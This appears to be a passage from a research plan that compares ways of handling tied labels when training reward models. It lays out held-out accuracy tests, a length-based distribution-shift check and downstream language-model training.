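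The researchers would train one reward model for each design, using the same starting model and labels each time. The designs are dropping the ties, giving them a target of 0.5, using a tie model, weighting the strict pairs by category difference, and fitting the labels directly. Two extra runs would settle the doubts about earlier results. One would train on strict pairs with DPO-RK's margin and no ties. The other would replace the ties with additional strict pairs, to check whether any improvement comes just from having more data.

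Each model would need three tests. Held-out strict pairs would measure the order between classes. If two models disagree on a tenth of the pairs, about 2,000 pairs are enough to reliably detect a 2-point difference in accuracy. The side-by-side comparisons would measure the spread within classes and show which gaps people agree with. To measure behaviour under distribution shift, the researchers could select training responses so that the better ones are usually longer, then test on pairs in which the better response is shorter.

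Finally, they would use each reward model to train a language model, both with and without dividing the rewards by their spread. If the reward models were as small as those of Liu, Pan and colleagues, the side-by-side comparisons would probably cost more than the training.
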